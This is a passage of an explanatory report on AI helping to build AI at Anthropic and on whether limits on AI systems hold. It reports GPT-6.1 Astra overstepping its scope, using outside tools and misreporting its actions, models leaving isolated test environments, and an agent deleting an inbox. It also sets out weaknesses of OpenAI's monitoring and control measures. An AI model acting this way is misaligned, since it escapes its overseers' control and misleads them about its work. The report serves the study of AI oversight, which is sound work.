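Other projects let the AI change more of the system. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which the AI can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. Ren and colleagues describe Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while solving a problem. This is convenient for the user, but it removes the pause between changing a system and using it, which was the main thing withholding code had protected.

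### Claude's share of the work on its successors

The most detailed public figures on AI's part in building its successors come from Anthropic. When the company filed to sell shares to the public, it reported that Claude had written over 90% of the code the company contributed in September 2026, the figure in the headline of LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). This figure measures the amount of code, and is weak evidence of how hard the code was to write or how much it was worth. An earlier post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, included a guess that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value.

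Writing code is also only part of building a model. Anthropic divides the work into research and engineering, and engineering includes overseeing the training as well as writing the code. Its figure for research and engineering together is much lower, with Claude leading 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the company got this number. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 kinds of task, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task. A separate copy of Claude then rated how far AI had taken over each kind, on a scale from 0 to 5. The scale comes from Epoch AI, a research group that had compiled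 and rated its own list of more than sixty AI research tasks. At level 4, the AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervise, and at level 5 it can do the task without human involvement.

Claude did not reach level 5 in any of the work Anthropic measured, but it at least collaborated in over 90% of it. The rise since February is large enough that it probably reflects a real change. The exact figure is less reliable, because one Claude model rated the work of others and Anthropic, which published the result, sells Claude. A company could also hand over a quarter of its tasks to AI and speed up very little if the remaining tasks were the slow ones.

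METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewed about 15 of its employees to measure how fast the company was improving its models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the pace on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier one, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

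Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

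*Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story published by KSL, reports Anthropic figures that are relevant to the argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano. About 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. For research that AI carried out itself, the share was 12%. So people do ask AI to work on safety, and safety may make up a larger share of AI's research than of theirs. But computing power is a poor measure of progress, and Yudkowsky predicted that AI's help would be worthless, not that nobody would ask for it.

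At a company like Anthropic, a rule against Claude editing its own weights would leave nearly all AI-assisted AI research unaffected. Preventing AI from helping to build its successors would mean keeping it out of AI research, or at least out of the parts that make models more capable. Some politicians have proposed banning recursive self-improvement by law, but Anthropic has commercial incentives to pursue it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the share filing as saying that the company's core plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails.

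## Whether the limits hold in practice

A limit on an AI system can fail because the system exceeds it or because the people who set it remove it. Several times in 2026, OpenAI had to deal with systems that exceeded their limits. Its repairs took time and computing power that a less careful rival could have used for its next model, and owners might remove limits to avoid that disadvantage.

### Overstepping without rebellion

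At the end of September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds, Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of whether it reported its actions accurately.

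According to the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Pearl (2026), *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, GPT-6.1 Astra carried on with tasks when it should have checked with the user first, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. The Journal also said the model wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done.

If a website rejects the customer's card when the travel assistant tries to book a hotel room, a lazy assistant would give up and a careful one would ask what to do. While still working only on its assigned task, an assistant with GPT-6.1 Astra's faults might find the number of a second card in an old email, pay with that, and report only that it had booked the room.

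Journalists disagreed about how sinister this was. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. Pearl calls it a faulty product that OpenAI was right not to ship, and sees no sign that it had "gone rogue". Pearl's reading fits the published facts better, because none of these reports describes the model pursuing an aim of its own, and its faults came with an improvement OpenAI had wanted. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that it had become more persistent in completing tasks. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, quotes a statement in which Jain described the problem as finding "the right line between staying within scope, but also avoiding laziness".

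That is only mildly reassuring. Omohundro's argument about the chess robot didn't require rebellion either, only a system that pushes towards a result and a limit in its way. A model that learns in training to keep going when it meets an obstacle may come to treat a request for permission as another one. The misreporting makes this worse, because an owner who relies on the model's account of its work would see only a finished booking.

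OpenAI did catch the fault, and gave up a planned release because of it. But a good test result for one model is weak evidence about the next. Earlier that month, OpenAI had described a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases when run without the public product's safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Within weeks, OpenAI had a successor to GPT-6 Astra that was worse at staying in scope.

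A test that finds no failures can also miss rare ones. If a model oversteps in none of 300 test cases, its true rate of overstepping could still be about 1%. At that rate, a model that did a million jobs a day would overstep 10,000 times each day.

### What OpenAI changed after July

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI models left an isolated test environment in July 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which models reached real organisations during evaluations.

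OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) sets out the company's response. The response combines Bostrom's two approaches, restricting what models can reach and training them to behave better, and adds monitoring in case either fails.

OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any job that runs model-written code. It designed its new network controls so that a breach of one job or supporting service would not by itself open a route to the internet. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds all the time instead of for one job. In its own laboratory, OpenAI is following the least-privilege rule that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. In an earlier statement, it promised restricted access to tools and better protection and encryption for model weights, which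 should make it harder for anyone, including a model, to copy or change the weights.

The changes to training target the faults that later appeared in GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said it would train models to be more honest about their actions and limitations, improve the systems that score behaviour in training so that they penalise unsafe actions, and discourage models from exploiting weaknesses in graders, tools or oversight. It would also train them on more situations where they could do harm through outside systems. GPT-6.1 Astra's results a few weeks later are a reason not to rely on such training alone, though OpenAI hasn't said how much of the new training that model received.

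OpenAI concedes that its earlier monitoring did not cover every training run in which models used tools. The new system checks a model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI's wording leaves this last step to people, although eWeek describes the process as halting immediately. A model could therefore continue for up to an hour after the system first detects a problem.

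These measures required more computing power and delayed training. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The company also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, when it restarted the run under the new requirements.

Two things may weaken the plan. First, OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. A model that guards against another with the same weights may also have the same blind spots. Drexler's designer and critic have this problem when one model plays both roles. Second, models are getting better at breaking into systems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected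 systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. An isolated environment is also software, so it may have flaws that no earlier model found.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes several layers of protection: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and further protections when the public does. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If two layers both depend on the model's honesty, for example, a model that oversteps its limits and misreports what it did defeats both.

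### Nine agents and a sepsis test

GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped the limits of its task, but an AI can also stick to such limits too rigidly. Drexler's scheme relies on many services that each do one bounded task. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested how safe the combined result is when AI agents divide the work among themselves.

In one experiment, a single agent wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Then a team of nine agents running on the same Claude model did the same job. A manager divided the work among eight coders, who couldn't message one another.

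The agents had two goals. The program should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and it should cost no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating someone cost $4,000, sending someone home cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The test group had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch 27 of them. Even if it treated nobody else, the bill would come to

27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500,

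or $1,445 per patient. The goals were incompatible, and the researchers wanted to see which one the agents would sacrifice.

The teams gave up far more sepsis detection than the single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's, missing 16 or 17 more cases out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and 5 points or less for two weaker models.

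A second experiment reversed the order, so the results don't show that better models make worse teams. The agents had to build a program that recommended news articles, and the most-viewed articles were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap this time, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

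Srinivasan and colleagues had another Claude model read the agents' transcripts to find the cause. In the sepsis experiment, teams were less likely to run the whole program on real data, less likely to notice that it was missing patients, and less likely to fix the problem if they did notice. Agents kept to their own part and left the harm for someone else to deal with. In people, psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, as when each bystander assumes that somebody else has called an ambulance.

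The researchers tried several remedies. The table gives estimates for the sepsis experiment across all five models.

| Arrangement | Gain in cases caught over the basic team (percentage points) | Share of the gain explained by more testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not statistically clear) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
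| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any file. The manager wrote the specification before dividing up the work, and the specification seems to have helped by making each coder more cautious. Using both a safety lead and a specification worked most reliably, though on the news task it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6. Having agents review each other's code did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. This is some evidence against Drexler's hope that critics would catch what designers missed.

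The experiments used only Anthropic models, and diffusion of responsibility explains the results of the news task less well. In a third set of tests, in which agents wrote consulting proposals, the gap was clear for one older model and smaller for most of the others. The biggest difference from Drexler's proposal is that no person took part in the experiments. In the kidney-drug example, people decide what happens after each service finishes, so someone other than the services is responsible for the result.

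The findings still count against the idea that limiting each part of a system automatically makes the whole system safe. They also complicate the advice to keep every agent's scope as small as possible, because the most effective single change was giving one agent authority over the entire project. In Drexler's arrangement, people would have that authority, which works as long as they have time to use it.

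### The pull towards systems that act

Human supervision is slow, and the essayist Gwern argues that competition will remove it. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* replies to Holden Karnofsky, who proposed in the early 2010s that advanced AI should work like Google Maps, which calculates and displays the best route but leaves the driving to you. Karnofsky called this a tool. An agent would also carry out the result. He found it reassuring that programmers can separate calculating from acting in almost any software and choose to display the answer. But this separation also makes it easy for an owner to turn a tool into an agent later by changing the last step.

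Gwern's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a whole process speeds up when one part of it does. Suppose an AI takes 60 minutes to prepare an insurance quote and a person takes 10 minutes to approve it. Removing the person would save 10 of the 70 minutes, or 14%. If a better AI prepares the quote in one minute, removing the person still saves 10 minutes, but that is now 91% of the total.

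In high-frequency trading, where firms compete to react within a tiny fraction of a second, people stopped approving individual trades long ago. One such firm, Knight Capital, lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012 when faulty software began trading. Gwern also sees signs that operational pressure is leading the people who oversee American military drones to approve decisions automatically, which would leave the limit formally in place but without effect.

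The essay's other argument is that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. For example, a system that picks each test after seeing the last result can find the dose at which a drug becomes toxic, among 1,024 possible doses, in ten tests, because each test halves the range. If somebody has to fix all the tests in advance, it takes about a thousand. Gwern adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by taking no action, so with enough experience it should never do worse than one.

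This argument is convincing about small choices, such as the next dose, but a system can make those choices without a bank account or an open-ended job. The laboratory service in the kidney example could pick its own experiments using only a set list of chemicals and machines. Gwern's argument is strong against Karnofsky's tools, which only give advice, and much weaker against Drexler's bounded agents. The economic argument is harder for Drexler to answer, because it applies wherever his services stop and wait for a person.

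The *Remote Labor Index* of Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gives some idea of how useful autonomous AI agents are. It tests them on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often their work is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

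A rise of that size changes what a sensible client would do. Suppose a freelancer charges $500 for a project, an AI attempt costs $20, and checking the attempt costs $50. If the attempt fails, the client hires the freelancer.

- At a success rate of 2.5%, trying the AI first costs $70 + 0.975 × $500 = $557.50 on average, so the client may as well go straight to the freelancer.
- At 41.3%, it costs $70 + 0.587 × $500 = $363.50, a saving of more than a quarter.

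These projects are bounded tasks, each with a brief and a delivery. The index therefore measures the value of letting an AI do a whole job by itself, not the value of letting it choose its own jobs. It also shows that most attempts still fail, so clients have a good reason to keep checking the work. That reason will weaken as success rates rise. If accepting bad work costs the client $600 and 95% of attempts succeed, checking costs $50 to avoid an expected loss of $30, and a client who counts only those costs will stop checking.

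### What liability and law can do

The client in that example has left out rare disasters. Suppose one project in 10,000 causes $10 million of damage. That adds $1,000 to the expected loss from each unchecked project, so the $50 check is cheap again if the client has to pay for the damage. Liability law can ensure this by making whoever removes a safeguard bear the cost. Insurers could have a similar effect by charging more to cover a system that acts without approval.

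Unreliability also gives companies a reason to limit AI systems, even without legal pressure. Pearl mentions an agent that deleted a Meta AI researcher's entire inbox without permission, and few businesses would buy a product that might do that to their customers. OpenAI gave up a more persistent model partly because of similar concerns. In medicine, as Drexler points out, the law already requires human oversight of patients' treatment, so a company can't get ahead of its rivals by omitting it.

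Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing at once may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. Both sides of this debate can cite good examples because industries differ. Limits should last longest where the owner pays for failures and every competitor faces the same rules, as in medicine. They are least secure in war, where opponents may not be bound by the same rules and victims usually can't sue.

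AI development has had few binding rules, so a lot depends on what companies promise. In the safety framework it published in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (quoted in Fortune, 2025). This means that the least careful company could set the standard for the rest. OpenAI has since begun to rewrite the framework.

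Agreement between companies would reduce the pressure. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed with staff a voluntary pause that rival laboratories would join, though consensus might be difficult. OpenAI has also promised to work with other laboratories on standards and to support international ways of deciding when development should slow or stop. A voluntary pause would still need a way to check that everyone had paused, because a company that secretly carried on would gain the most.

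### Banning superintelligence, or the route to it

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

The magazine Reason made its main objection in the headline of a November article, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. Any useful list of precursors runs this risk, because it has to catch a system before it becomes superintelligent, and the abilities that would give early warning, such as skill at programming or at long tasks, are largely ones customers already pay for. A narrower list would spare existing products but might let a dangerous system through. The bill also makes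 little allowance for the possibility that limits could make a superintelligence safe. Suleyman's humanist superintelligence would be illegal if it met the legal definition, however narrow its tasks were.

In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, a priority for the next Congress. It would leave existing products on sale and target the process many people fear most. But it is hard to say where that process begins when Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. If the law covered only an AI that builds its successor without human help, a company could comply by keeping one engineer to approve each step, and Amdahl's law suggests that engineer would have little time to check each one. A law covering any AI contribution to AI research would forbid the way the leading laboratories now write most of their code.

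A threshold between those extremes would require a measure of AI's contribution that regulators could check for themselves. The best public figures come from Anthropic, and outsiders can't check much of the evidence behind them. An American law would also need matching laws abroad, or the research could move.
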